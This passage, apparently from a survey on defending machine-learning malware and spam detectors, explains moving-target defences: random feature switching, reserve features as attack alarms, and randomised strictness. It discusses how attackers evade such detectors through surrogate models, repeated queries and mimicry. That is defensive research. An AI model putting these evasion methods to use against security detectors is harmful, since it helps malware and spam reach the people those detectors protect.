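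A defender should keep the choice of feature set hidden as well as unpredictable. The system should use a cryptographic random number generator, because an attacker can sometimes compute an ordinary generator's future outputs from its past ones. It should also avoid revealing which classifier replied, as a rejection notice would if it mentioned the sending server's location. Response times can also reveal the classifier. Propp and Zahedi's classifiers, for example, took different amounts of time to reach a verdict. A defender can prevent this by returning every answer after the same delay.

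### Random switching inside a processor

After seven generations of retraining had failed, Khasawneh and colleagues built detectors that pick a feature set at random. They tried four versions. One switched between two of the feature types from their earlier experiments, and another switched among all three. The other two used the same feature types but measured each over both a longer and a shorter window, which doubled the number of detectors to switch among, to four and six.

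The attacker trained surrogates as before, using each feature type alone and then all of them together. Against a fixed detector, a surrogate with the right settings had made no errors. Against the switching versions the surrogates did much worse, and their accuracy fell further as the researchers added more detectors. There is a simple reason for this. A surrogate gives the same answer every time it sees the same measurements, but the switching detector does not, so even the best surrogate will be wrong some of the time whenever the underlying detectors disagree. (Khasawneh and colleagues turn this into a formal bound.)

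When the researchers used these poorer surrogates to disguise malware, the disguises no longer hid it. Again, the versions with more variety resisted better. This is encouraging, but the disguises consisted of added instructions, and the evasion method focused on the instruction mix. Deliberately altering all three feature types at once would have been a harder test.

When Khasawneh and colleagues added the three-detector version to an open-source processor design, chip area increased by 1.72% and power consumption by 0.78%. Going from three detectors to six should add little more, because two detectors that measure the same feature over different windows can share the circuits that collect it.

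*Defending Hardware-based Malware Detectors against Adversarial Attacks* (Kuruvila, Kundu and Basu, 2020) tests a similar idea on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. Its processor has counters for 20 kinds of event, and the researchers collected four at a time. They grouped counters that correlated with one another and were useful for detecting malware, then trained a classifier on each group. The detector reads the counters at intervals such as 10 milliseconds and picks a classifier at random for each reading.

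The attack ran a harmless-looking helper program alongside the malware. The helper generated many wrong branch guesses and cache misses, which distorted the counts that a fixed detector relied on. The researchers ran 50 new malware samples with and without the helper, then passed the disguised ones to a system that switched between two classifiers.

| Type of classifier | Undisguised malware, fixed detector | Disguised malware, fixed detector | Disguised malware, switching detector |
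|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 74.2% | 54.0% | 72.4% |
| Neural network | 72.1% | 51.0% | 73.2% |

Kuruvila and colleagues call these figures precision, but they define a false positive as malware labelled harmless, so the figures are actually the share of malware that the detector recognises. A coin toss would score 50%, so the attack made the fixed detector nearly useless, while the switching detector recovered almost all of the loss.

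This doesn't show that switching was responsible. The researchers had designed the disguises to beat the fixed detector, and one of the two new classifiers left out both counters the helper was meant to inflate. Using that classifier permanently might have worked just as well. Kuruvila and colleagues also report that their defence remained effective against strengthened versions of the attack.

Kuruvila and colleagues greatly overestimate how hard the system is to guess. With 20 counters and at most four in a set, there are 6,195 possible feature sets, and a defender could choose any collection of two or more of them. That makes about 7.6 × 10¹⁸⁶⁴ possible collections, and they treat one divided by this number as the attacker's chance of success. But an attacker only needs to build malware that gets past the classifiers in use, which doesn't require identifying the exact collection, and the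 system in this experiment had just two classifiers.

### Measurements that depend on a secret key

Some network intrusion detectors use a secret key to set how they measure traffic. Anagram, which researchers at Columbia University published in 2006, learned the short byte sequences that occur in normal traffic and raised an alarm at packets with too many unfamiliar ones. An attacker could try to evade it by padding a malicious packet with normal-looking bytes. To counter this, Anagram could split each packet into parts according to a secret random mask and score the parts separately, so that the attacker couldn't tell how much padding would end up in each part. KIDS, a detector from 2010, split packets into words at a secret set of characters and scored the words.

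A key like this is closer to what Kerckhoffs had in mind than a pool of four feature sets is, because it has far more possible values and a defender can replace it without thinking of new features. But every key leads to the same general kind of measurement, so an attack that looks normal however the detector groups the bytes will get past it under any key.

### Retiring exposed sets

A fixed pool of feature sets gives less protection as the adversary learns about the sets in it. Ryan and colleagues distinguish "naive" moving target defences, which cycle through a fixed pool of models, from "full" ones, which keep replacing the models while the system runs. They consider fixed pools inadequate for internet-connected devices such as cameras and sensors, because an attacker can buy a device and study every model on it. Among 122 papers of interest, they found only four systems that renewed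 their models. Three of these classify images, and the other, MTDroid, detects Android malware.

These systems differ in what triggers a replacement. Morphence, one of the image classifiers, replaces its whole pool after a set number of queries. Ryan and colleagues point out that an attacker who floods the system with queries might reach that number before the new models are ready, or keep the system too busy to build them. MTDroid also replaces its models after too many failures. Ryan and colleagues doubt that this would work in practice, because a detector in use cannot count the malware it has missed.

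The defender also needs to produce new models quickly. DeepMTD, an image classifier for road signs, took about 45 minutes to produce 20. Its successor, Sardino, needs only milliseconds, but it doesn't check whether the new models are accurate. Checking 100 of them took 7.2 seconds, which is too long for a moving car.

All four systems renew their models without changing the kind of measurement, and a computer can do this unattended. Retiring a feature set is harder. With four sets in the pool, losing one raises the adversary's chance of guessing the active set from 25% to 33%, and replacing it requires new features unless the defender has kept some in reserve. The defender could instead regroup the old features, and Kuruvila and colleagues calculated that twenty counters allow thousands of groupings. But an attacker who has learned to inflate the count of cache misses can do so whichever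 group contains that counter.

### Hydra and switching for wider coverage

Hydra switches mainly because its detector cannot measure everything at once, whereas all these other designs switch mainly to confuse an adversary. Processors can count dozens of kinds of event but usually only four to eight at the same time, so any fixed choice leaves most of them unmeasured. Combining several classifiers doesn't cover more events if they all use the same counts.

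Propp and Zahedi chose 21 events and grouped them into 11 feature sets of two to six events each. Some sets came from earlier papers, while others covered one part of the processor's activity, such as branches or the data cache. For each set they trained five types of classifier, which together act as one detector. They divided every recording of a running program into three equal time slices. Hydra can use any of the 11 sets in each slice, which allows 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 sequences.

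To learn which sequences to use, they trained the detectors on 80% of the training data and tried every sequence on the other 20%. Let pᵢₛ be the confidence, between 0 and 1, with which sequence s judges program i to be malware. Let yᵢ be 1 if the program really is malware and 0 if it is harmless. Hydra looks for probabilities xₛ, which must add up to 1, that maximise

Σᵢ [ yᵢqᵢ − log(1 + exp(qᵢ)) ], where qᵢ = Σₛ xₛpᵢₛ

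The total rises when the mixture gives high scores to malware and low scores to harmless programs. Once deployed, Hydra draws a sequence for each new program according to these probabilities, switches the counters at the end of each slice, and combines the three results into one verdict.

The data came from about 5,000 malicious programs and 19,000 samples of harmless activity. The researchers split the malware by date, so that the detectors never trained on malware newer than the malware they were tested on. Harmless samples made up 90% of the test set, as most activity on a real computer is harmless.

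With so few malicious samples, accuracy is misleading, because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 90% of the time. Propp and Zahedi therefore rely on the F1 score. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of malware that sets off an alarm. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An F1 score is high only when precision and recall are both high. A detector that flagged every item in this test set would have perfect recall but only 10% precision, so its F1 score would be 0.18.

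| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed feature set | 57.8% | 99.5% | 0.731 | 7.9% |
| Hydra | 77.5% | 99.7% | 0.872 | 3.1% |

In relative terms, Hydra's F1 score was 19.32% higher than that of the best fixed set, and its false positive rate was 60.23% lower. Among 1,000 programs, 900 of them harmless, false alarms would fall from about 71 to 28. Recall hardly changed, because every fixed set already caught about 99% of the malware. The wider coverage mostly helped Hydra recognise harmless programs that looked malicious on a single feature set.

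Hydra required little extra computing. It took at most 0.925 milliseconds to classify each 140-millisecond window, or 0.7% of the window's length, and learning the schedule took 28 seconds. A version that used less computing, with single classifiers instead of groups of five, still reached an F1 score of 0.845.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from switching. Hydra averages its classifiers' confidence scores, giving extra weight to very confident ones, whereas the fixed detectors took a simple majority vote. When Propp and Zahedi had Hydra use yes-or-no votes too, its F1 score fell to 0.704 and its false positive rate rose to 9.4%, slightly worse than the best fixed set. A fixed detector that averaged confidence scores as Hydra does would have made a fairer comparison. Most of the harmless samples came from benchmark suites, which measure a computer's speed, so the false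 positive rate on an office computer could be quite different.

Propp and Zahedi did not test Hydra against an adaptive adversary. They suggest that drawing the sequence at random could make evasion harder, but leave the question to future work and acknowledge that a learned schedule might create new weaknesses. One likely weakness is predictability, because the formula that sets the probabilities rewards only accuracy and so may settle on a few sequences and use them nearly all the time, much as StratDef did with one model. This would not reduce Hydra's coverage, but an adversary who learned the most frequently used sequence would know which events to disguise in each slice.

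## What is gained by holding some features in reserve?

Switching eventually exposes every feature set, because an adversary can learn from the classifier's verdicts while each set is active. A defender can instead keep some informative features in reserve by leaving them out of the deployed classifier, as Tegjyot Sethi, Mehmed Kantardzic and two colleagues propose in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*. They assume that a determined adversary will get past any classifier in the end, so the reserved features are meant to help the defender notice the attack and recover from it.

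### The two-feature example with a reserve

In the two-feature example of data nullification, the classifier accepts any item with feature A or feature B, and the harmless item has both. An adversary who picks at random among the three combinations that pass (A only, B only, or both) will match the harmless item one time in three.

A patient adversary tests the features instead of picking at random. They submit one item with only A and another with only B, see that the classifier accepts both, and conclude that each feature makes an item look harmless. From then on they send items with both features, and retraining cannot help.

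Now suppose the defender puts B in reserve and accepts anything with A.

| Item has | Classifier accepts A or B | Classifier accepts A, with B in reserve | What still separates it from the harmless item |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | passes | passes | nothing |
| A only | passes | passes | B |
| B only | passes | blocked | A |
| Neither | blocked | blocked | A and B |

Changing B never changes the verdict, so the adversary has no reason to forge it, and an attack that forges only A leaves the defender B to recover with. But an adversary who sets B by tossing a coin will match the harmless item half the time, which is worse for the defender than one time in three. With only two features, the reserve therefore helps against adversaries who learn from their queries and slightly hurts against those who guess. Guessing gets harder as the reserve grows. With one deployed feature and nine in reserve,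 only one of the 512 combinations that pass matches the harmless item on every feature.

The email filter's owner could hold a third feature in reserve, the share of recipients who are strangers to the sender. The disguised spam, with its single link and 400-day-old account, would still go to strangers, so the owner could use this feature to find it later. Until then, the spam would reach people's inboxes, but a filter that used the feature from the start would have blocked it.

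### Measuring what an attack leaves behind

To measure this on real data, the researchers train 50 simple classifiers on the original training data, each with a random half of the features, and have them vote on every successful attack. If the adversary has forged only some of the features, classifiers that rely on those will vote "harmless" and many of the others will vote "malicious". The adversarial margin density is the share of successful attacks on which the vote is split:

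adversarial margin density = (successful attacks with |h − m| ≤ θ) ÷ (all successful attacks)

Here h and m are the shares of classifiers that vote "harmless" and "malicious", and θ sets how close the vote must be. The researchers use θ = 0.5, so an attack counts if between 13 and 37 of the 50 classifiers vote "harmless". If 112 of 200 successful attacks fall in that range, the density is 0.56.

A high density helps the defender in two ways. A rise in split votes can signal an attack before anyone has labelled any items. A split vote also means that some features still look malicious, so a retrained classifier can use them.

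However, an attack falls outside the range whether 45 of the 50 classifiers vote "malicious" or 45 vote "harmless". An attack that 45 classifiers call malicious would be easy to catch, so a low density isn't always bad.

### An experiment with half the features withheld

The researchers tested the idea on five datasets: mouse movements by people and bots, phishing web pages, two pairs of handwritten digits, and artificial data. For each dataset, they trained the deployed classifier on a random half of the features.

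The simulated adversary could only submit items and read the verdicts. It used these verdicts to train 50 classifiers of its own, discarded any test item on which fewer than 90% of them agreed, and blended the rest into new attacks. Against a phishing classifier that used every feature, this filtering lowered the attacks' margin density from 0.62 to 0.19.

| Data | Accuracy, all features | Accuracy, half withheld | Margin density, all features | Margin density, half withheld | Attacks that also fooled a reserve classifier |
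|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 100% | 100% | 0.01 | 0.172 | 67% |
| Mouse movements | 100% | 100% | 0.002 | 0.075 | 65% |
| Phishing pages | 93.1% | 89.4% | 0.19 | 0.562 | 47% |
| Digits 0 and 8 | 97.1% | 95.1% | 0.22 | 0.648 | 32% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 99.5% | 94.9% | 0.16 | 0.517 | 32% |

About 99% of attacks got past the deployed classifier whether or not features were withheld. But withholding them raised the margin density on every dataset, and on phishing pages it nearly cancelled the effect of the adversary's filtering.

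The researchers call the loss of accuracy marginal, but it seems larger than that. Mistakes per 1,000 rose from 69 to 106 on phishing pages, and from 5 to 51 on the digits 1 and 7. The defender makes these extra mistakes even when no one is attacking. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020) also warn, in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, that selecting fewer features can make a classifier less secure against evasion. This experiment couldn't show this effect because nearly every attack succeeded anyway.

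The last column of the table gives the share of attacks that also got past a classifier trained only on the withheld features. Between a third and two-thirds of the attacks fooled this classifier, even though the adversary had never been able to query it. Much of this was probably luck, because the adversary had no guidance on how to set the withheld features and a classifier with only two possible answers will accept many arbitrary items. Still, a defender who responded to the phishing attack only by swapping in the reserve classifier would let 47% of it through. Labelling some of the attacks and retraining on all the features should work better.

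### Using the reserve as an alarm

The only direct follow-up so far seems to be *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018), by Sethi and Kantardzic, two of the same researchers. They ranked the features by how well each one separates the classes and assigned them alternately to two classifiers. One classifier produces the system's output. The reserve classifier also classifies every item, but its results never leave the system, so an adversary cannot probe it.

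The system keeps a running average of how often the two disagree. After each item it computes

new average = λ × old average + (1 − λ) × d

where d is 1 if the classifiers disagree and 0 if they agree. It raises an alarm when the average moves more than three standard deviations from its normal level. Suppose the classifiers normally disagree on 5% of emails, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, so that the alarm sounds at 8%. If an attack pushes disagreement up to 40% and λ is 0.998, the average will cross 8% after about 45 emails. People then label the next few hundred items, and the system retrains both classifiers if accuracy really has fallen.

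Sethi and Kantardzic ran five attacks in a row, each aimed at the newly retrained classifier. They compared the reserve with an older alarm, from *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017), that counts the items in a classifier's zone of uncertainty. The table shows accuracy over the whole sequence.

| Data | Never retrained | Older alarm | Reserve, same split kept | Reserve, features dealt again | Every item labelled |
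|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 55.1% | 54.9% | 87.7% | 90.5% | 94.8% |
| Mouse movements | 54.8% | 54.9% | 96.5% | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| Phishing pages | 50.7% | 62.4% | 93.1% | 94.7% | 95.7% |
| Digits 0 and 8 | 52.9% | 73.0% | 91.5% | 93.5% | 95.0% |

The older alarm missed most of the attacks because the adversary had filtered out the uncertain items. The reserve caught them and came close to the accuracy of a system in which people label everything, while needing labels for only 5% to 7% of items.

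However, the comparison does not include having people check a random 1% of items, which would take little work. Half the items in these tests were malicious, so a successful attack cut accuracy to about 50%, and the checks would probably have revealed that drop too.

The reserve has a clearer advantage when attacks are so rare that random checks seldom find one. In a test on artificial data where 5% of items were malicious, the defender could label only 25 items after an alarm. A random selection included about one malicious item. When the defender took up to half of the 25 from items on which the two classifiers disagreed, about twelve were malicious, and the F1 score rose from 0.66 to 0.84.

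Smutz and Stavrou (2016), in *When a Tree Falls*, provide separate evidence that disagreement can reveal evasion attempts. They changed PDFrate, their PDF scanner, to label a file "uncertain" when too many of its trees disagreed. It then labelled most evasion attempts uncertain, including the mimicry attacks from two earlier studies, while the trees agreed on the vast majority of files from a real network. Giving each classifier a different random subset of the features mattered most. But PDFrate held no features in reserve, and those attackers had not tried to avoid disagreement, unlike the filtering adversary in Sethi and Kantardzic's experiments.

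### Finding the reserve, or going around it

The researchers' reply to Kerckhoffs's principle, that the adversary may know which features exist, addresses only querying. An adversary with their own labelled examples can work out which features are informative, then query the classifier to find those that don't affect its verdicts, which are probably in reserve. A stolen feature list would reveal the reserve directly. By Carlini and colleagues' test for secrets, a reserve resists extraction by queries alone but is hard to replace once it leaks.

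No experiment has yet tested a reserve of features against an adversary who knows it exists, and a related defence did badly in that situation. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019) planted traps in neural networks, and the traps caught attacks made with a range of standard methods. Two attacks designed with the traps in mind broke the basic version of the defence.

An adversary can also attack without knowing which features matter, by starting from a harmless item and changing it as little as possible. In reverse mimicry, which Smutz and Stavrou describe, the attacker hides malware inside a real, harmless PDF, sometimes in a compressed section that PDFrate doesn't unpack. Most of the file's measurements, including any that the defender has held back, are then still those of a harmless document. Smutz and Stavrou's version of PDFrate still marked most of these files as uncertain, so the imitation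 was not perfect. If it were, only a feature that measured the hidden content would help.

A more ordinary problem is that a reserved feature can be correlated with the features in use, so an attacker who changes those may change it too. If the spammer moved the offers onto a web page, the messages would get shorter, and a defender who had kept message length in reserve would find it already spoofed. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) uses the term "side-effect features" for those that change because the altered item still has to be a working program. Such changes could expose an attack or help to hide it. In *MAB-Malware* (2020), disguised files that evaded one malware classifier often evaded another that used different features. One classifier used 2,350 extracted measurements and the other used the file's raw bytes.

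Sethi and Kantardzic's way of dividing the features may make this worse. They rank the features and assign them alternately to the two classifiers. Near-duplicate features tend to have similar ranks, so one can easily end up in each classifier. A spammer who forged the deployed feature would then also forge its near-duplicate in the reserve. Sethi and Kantardzic acknowledge that correlated features need a more careful split, and suggest following natural boundaries where the data has them. For example, a system that checks both faces and fingerprints could deploy one and reserve the other.

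The alarm can miss attacks or go off falsely. In the email example, if the reserve classifier rejects half the disguised spam, an adversary can hold the average below 8% indefinitely by keeping disguised spam below about 7% of all mail. Sethi and Kantardzic halved the threshold in their tests with rare attacks, but a lower threshold makes false alarms more likely. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that several common methods for detecting changes in data can miss changes that follow certain patterns. An adversary might also set off the alarm on purpose. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes attackers who inject data to cause false alarms or misdirect the retraining. A defender with a reserve would need several hundred labels for each false alarm.

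### How often can a defender use the same reserve?

Reserve features can stay hidden through many attacks if they are used only to raise alarms. In Sethi and Kantardzic's tests, the reserve kept working over five rounds when the defender retrained both the deployed and reserve classifiers without moving any features between them. But if the adversary's items already match harmless ones on every deployed feature, the defender must add reserve features to the deployed classifier, where the adversary's next queries can reveal their importance.

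Reassigning all the features after each attack has the same drawback. It improved accuracy by up to three percentage points in the five-attack test, but the simulated adversary started afresh each time. A real one could remember what earlier rounds revealed and eventually learn about every feature. Sethi and Kantardzic warn of this, although they found no record of such an attack, and advise defenders to keep the same split for as long as it works.

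*Post-breach Recovery* (2022) describes a system that replaces a neural network after someone steals it. Each new version has to resist attacks built from any combination of the stolen ones. The system changes the model rather than the features, but a defender who repeatedly draws on reserved features would have to meet the same standard.

The number of replacements also depends on how much useful information the data contains. Sethi and Kantardzic divided the features of each of five security datasets into as many separate sets as they could while keeping every set's accuracy within five percentage points of a classifier that used all the features. Two collections of spam allowed six and seven sets, and the mouse movements allowed five. The phishing pages and a collection of network attacks allowed only two each, so a defender could replace the deployed features once before having to find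 new ones.

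## How much protection does switching give against an adversary who expects it?

Many of the adversaries in the experiments on switching did not know that the defence changed, or forgot everything between rounds. A real adversary may notice that the same message gets different answers at different times, or may read the paper that describes the system. They can then look for an item that gets past every feature set instead of guessing which one is active. The remaining protection depends on how hard such an item is to find.

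### When to switch at random and when not to

*Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) studies a defender who uses one classifier with probability p and a second with probability 1 − p. The two classifiers disagree on a share Δ of ordinary items. In a targeted attack, the adversary chooses one classifier and builds an item that gets past it. The item always gets through if that classifier is in use, and gets through with probability 1 − Δ if the other one is.

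An attack on the first classifier therefore succeeds with probability

p + (1 − p)(1 − Δ) = 1 − (1 − p)Δ

and an attack on the second with probability 1 − pΔ. The adversary will attack whichever classifier the defender uses more, so the defender does best with p = ½, which holds the adversary's success to 1 − Δ/2. This is true even if one classifier is much more accurate than the other, because their accuracy doesn't appear in either formula.

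Switching gives less protection against targeted attacks when the classifiers are accurate. Two classifiers that each get 5% of items wrong can disagree on at most 10% of them, so a targeted attack succeeds at least 95% of the time. Two that each get 30% wrong could disagree on as many as 60%, which would cut the attack's success to 70%. Vorobeychik and Li take this as a sign that a defender shouldn't plan for targeted attacks alone, not as a reason to use inaccurate classifiers.

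The model also rests on the doubtful assumption that two classifiers disagree about disguised items as often as they do about ordinary ones, most of which are easy enough for both to get right. In the earlier example of two spam filters, filter B blocked 80% of the messages that a spammer had tailored to filter A. Two filters that are each 95% accurate on ordinary mail could easily do the same, and an attack on A would then succeed 60% of the time under even switching, not 95%. If the filters are not equally good at catching each other's tailored messages, as in that example, the best split also moves slightly away from even. Switching can also give less protection than the model implies, if the change that defeats one filter always defeats the other. The defender needs to know how often each classifier catches items built to beat the other, and ordinary test data can't show that.

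Vorobeychik and Li reach almost the opposite answer for indiscriminate attacks, in which the adversary cannot tailor individual items and instead tampers with a broad range of them. In the simplest version, the tampering causes a fixed share of items to be misclassified whichever classifier is in use. The defender can affect only the rest, and should therefore always use the more accurate classifier. The exception is when that classifier is also much easier to tamper with. If the adversary targets whichever classifier is used more, switching evenly between the two can draw the attack towards the one that is harder to tamper with.

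Real attacks fall between indiscriminate and targeted. Vorobeychik and Li place spam towards the indiscriminate end and spear phishing, in which a criminal writes to a particular victim, towards the targeted end.

### How well can an adversary copy a switching detector?

Vorobeychik and Li also prove that if a defender can efficiently learn a fixed classifier, an adversary can efficiently copy it. If an algorithm can learn a certain kind of rule for separating spam from harmless mail, the adversary can run the same algorithm on messages labelled by the filter. Copying the filter is the easier task because some rule of that kind matches the filter's labels perfectly, while there may be no such rule that matches the true labels perfectly. The proof assumes that the adversary knows what kind of rule to look for and which features it uses.

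Switching spoils the copy, and Khasawneh and colleagues adapt Vorobeychik and Li's theory to set limits on the copying error of their switching malware detector:

minᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ pⱼΔᵢⱼ ≤ e ≤ 2 maxᵢ εᵢ

Here e is the lowest error rate a surrogate can reach when predicting the switching detector's verdicts, even if the adversary makes unlimited queries. A limited number of queries adds some error, which shrinks as the number grows. For any two detectors i and j in the pool, pⱼ is the probability that j is on duty, Δᵢⱼ is the share of programs on which i and j disagree, and εᵢ is the share that i classifies wrongly.

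The sum on the left is the error of a surrogate that copies detector i perfectly. It errs only when another detector is in use and disagrees with i. The minimum is there because the adversary copies whichever detector gives the smallest error. With two detectors, the left-hand side is exact, and e equals Δ times the smaller of p and 1 − p. If they disagree on 20% of programs (Δ = 0.2) and each is used half the time (p = 0.5), the best surrogate gets 10% of verdicts wrong.

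But with three or more detectors, the left-hand side is not a lower limit, because the adversary doesn't have to copy any single detector. Suppose three detectors take equal turns and disagree on 30% of programs, and each is the odd one out equally often. A surrogate that copies one detector gets 13.3% of verdicts wrong, while one that copies the majority gets 10% wrong. Vorobeychik and Li point out that their formula is exact only for two classifiers.

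Khasawneh and colleagues also overstate the error in their own example. For two detectors with error rates of 20% and 10%, used equally often, they put the copying error between 15% and 40%. Such detectors must disagree on between 10% and 30% of programs, so the copying error is really half that, between 5% and 15%. Their measurements are more encouraging, with a copying error of about 25% against the version with six detectors.

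The right-hand side of the formula limits how much protection switching between accurate detectors can give. Detectors that are nearly always right nearly always agree, so the adversary can copy the whole system by copying any one of them. Khasawneh and colleagues therefore recommend a pool of simple, fairly inaccurate detectors, and recover some of the lost accuracy by averaging the verdicts over several stretches of a program's run.

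Vorobeychik and Li saw the same effect with real email. Using public emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company, they split the message features into two non-overlapping sets, trained a classifier on each, and switched between the classifiers evenly. Switching made copying much harder when the classifiers had learned from few messages. With more training data the advantage faded, probably because both classifiers improved and came to agree.

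Evasion can still be easy when the copying error is large, because all of the unavoidable error comes from items on which the detectors disagree. An adversary most wants to find items that every detector passes. The answer on those items never varies, so a surrogate can learn it as easily as it would from a fixed detector.

### Varying how strict the detector is

Random choice can help even a defender who never changes the features. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) model an attacker who keeps the profit from an attack even if the defender detects it, but who then faces a penalty, such as losing the chance to attack again. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own.

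Suppose an app store looks for malicious apps that earn money from hidden advertisements. An app can run at one of four levels of advertising, which earn a malicious developer 1, 2, 3 or 4. One app in five is malicious. Detection costs the attacker 5 and is worth 5 to the store, while flagging an honest app costs the store 5. The equilibrium looks like this:

| Level and profit | Honest apps at this level | Malicious apps at this level | Chance that the store flags the app | Attacker's average profit after penalties |
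|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 25% | 40% | 0% | 2 |
| 3 | 10% | 40% | 20% | 2 |
| 4 | 5% | 20% | 40% | 2 |

To produce these chances, the store flags nothing 60% of the time, only level 4 20% of the time, and both levels 3 and 4 20% of the time. A fixed rule would not last. If the store always flagged levels 3 and 4, every attacker would move to level 2. The store would then be flagging only honest apps and would do better to stop, but once it stopped, the attackers would go back to level 4. Under the random rule, an attacker earns the same average profit at levels 2, 3 and 4 and has no reason to move.

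The attackers only partly imitate honest apps. Malicious apps appear at levels 3 and 4 in the same two-to-one ratio as honest ones, but none use level 1, where most honest apps are but attackers earn little. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that, in general, the attacker copies the pattern of normal behaviour over the most profitable part of its range and ignores the rest.

This is a good argument for randomness but not for switching features. The defender in the game may use any classifier, including one that ignores some features, but can do no better than varying a single cut-off on how much the attacker stands to gain. This strategy requires the defender to know what each kind of attack is worth to the attacker, which many defenders can only guess. The model also excludes spam filtering, as Dritsoula and colleagues acknowledge, because a spammer earns nothing from a blocked message.

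### Evading one detector or both

Suppose a defender has two detectors that use different features and picks one at random, with equal odds, for each check. One attack always gets past the first detector but never the second, and another always gets past both.

| The attack evades | One attempt succeeds | At least one of ten succeeds | All ten succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
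| Both detectors | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the adversary is a phisher who needs one message to arrive, switching achieves almost nothing against even the weaker attack, because they can send ten and expect about five to get through. The defender would have to notice the blocked messages and act on them, for instance by closing the sender's account. A program that runs for a long time is in a worse position, since it may have to pass ten checks in a row, and its chance of doing so is about one in a thousand. (That assumes a single alarm is enough to stop it. A detector that averages its verdicts would raise about five alarms in ten checks, and the defender would have to decide whether five is too many.)

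The defender could also run both detectors on everything and block any item that either one flags. This would stop the weaker attack every time, but it would add one detector's false alarms to the other's. Switching makes more sense when the defender can't tolerate the extra false alarms or can't take both sets of measurements at once.

Neither arrangement stops an attack that evades both detectors, so the protection depends on how much harder that attack is to build than one that evades a single detector. Suppose one disguise in ten gets past each detector. If success against one is independent of success against the other, one disguise in 100 gets past both, and one in 10,000 gets past four such detectors. But if half of the disguises that beat the first detector also beat the second, one in 20 gets past both, and the adversary needs to try only about twice as many disguises as against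 one detector. An adversary with good surrogates can test them on their own computer without alerting anyone.

Khasawneh and colleagues confirmed that an attacker who knows exactly which detectors are in the pool can evade their system, for example by disguising the malware against each detector in turn. They leave this attacker out of their threat model, partly because the extra instructions for every disguise slow the malware down, but that probably wouldn't deter someone who only wants to steal a password once.

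### Sending the same query five times

An adversary doesn't need to know the detectors to find items that all of them pass. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* tests this with an ensemble of 50 simple classifiers, each trained on a random half of the features. If 80% of them vote "harmless" on an item, the system labels it harmless with 80% probability. This is equivalent to picking one of the 50 at random for each query, so the experiment tests feature switching with many overlapping feature sets.

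The random answers cut the success of attacks by an average of 22.9% across five datasets when the adversary trusted every answer. The researchers then simulated an adversary who sent each exploratory query five times and treated an item as harmless only if it passed all five. An item has a 3% chance of passing all five if half the classifiers pass it, a 33% chance if 80% do, and a 90% chance if 98% do. Repeating queries therefore helps the adversary find items that nearly all the classifiers pass.

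This adversary regained 16.7% and came within 5.1% of the result against the same ensemble without random answers. Since about 97% of attacks had beaten the ensemble that always followed the majority, more than 90% must have succeeded against the one that gave random answers. The adversary needed five times as many exploratory queries to do this. The task was easier than disguising real malware, because the adversary wanted any item that would pass and didn't have to keep a particular program working.

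A defender could respond by using a secret key and the item's contents to choose which classifier handles it. The same item would then always get the same answer, so sending it five times would reveal no more than sending it once. The adversary would have to send five slightly different versions instead, which is more work but still feasible.

### Four moving defences against Android and Windows malware

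In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (2025), Rashid and Such compared four defences against the same attacks. All four switch or replace models without changing the features. Every model in a pool takes the same yes-or-no features as input, such as whether a program uses a particular library or asks for a particular permission.

| Defence | How it is meant to move | What it did in the tests |
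|---|---|---|
| DeepMTD | Builds new variants of a neural network when the system is idle | Mostly gave the same answers |
| MTDeep | Picks a model at random, with probabilities from a game | Always used one model |
| Morphence | Replaces its pool after a set number of queries | Gave the same answers until then |
| StratDef | Picks among models of different types | Sometimes changed its answers |

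Rashid and Such were testing their own system, StratDef, against its rivals, but their strongest attacks beat it too.

Rashid and Such used two collections of Android apps, DREBIN and AndroZoo, and one of Windows programs, SLEIPNIR. Their black-box attacker saw only verdicts and had a rough idea of the kind of features used. Their gray-box attacker also had the defender's training data. Neither attacker knew that the defence kept changing, but Rashid and Such designed the attacks to work if it did.

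In the surrogate attack, the attacker trained a decision tree, a random forest, a neural network and a support vector machine as surrogates. A disguise had to get past at least three of the four before the attacker tried it on the real defence. As in the two-detector example, a disguise that beats several different models is more likely to beat whichever one the defence is using. In the query attack, the attacker used no surrogates and added features of harmless programs to the malware one at a time until it passed. The black-box attacker chose these features at random, while the gray-box attacker began with the ones most common in harmless programs.

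The table shows the share of disguised items that got through. The averages for the query attacks include some defences that don't move.

| Attack | DREBIN (Android) | SLEIPNIR (Windows) | AndroZoo (Android) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box surrogate attacks, average | 56% | 13% | 50% |
| Black-box surrogate attacks, highest | 96% | 42% | 96% |
| Black-box query attack, average | 72% | 69% | 90% |
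| Black-box query attack, highest | 99% | 91% | 100% |
| Gray-box query attack, average | 85% | 91% | 80% |
| Gray-box query attack, highest | 99% | 94% | 100% |

The figures for surrogate attacks count only disguises that had already evaded the attacker's surrogates, so the share of all malware that could get through this way is lower. Windows programs were harder to disguise than Android ones because the attacker could only add features to Windows programs, but could also remove some from Android programs.

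The black-box query attack defeated most of the defences within about 100 queries on Android and 150 on Windows. StratDef did better than most, as the same attack succeeded against it only about 20% of the time on DREBIN, and surrogate attacks on AndroZoo almost never worked. But Rashid and Such found that the gray-box query attack could often evade both StratDef and Morphence.

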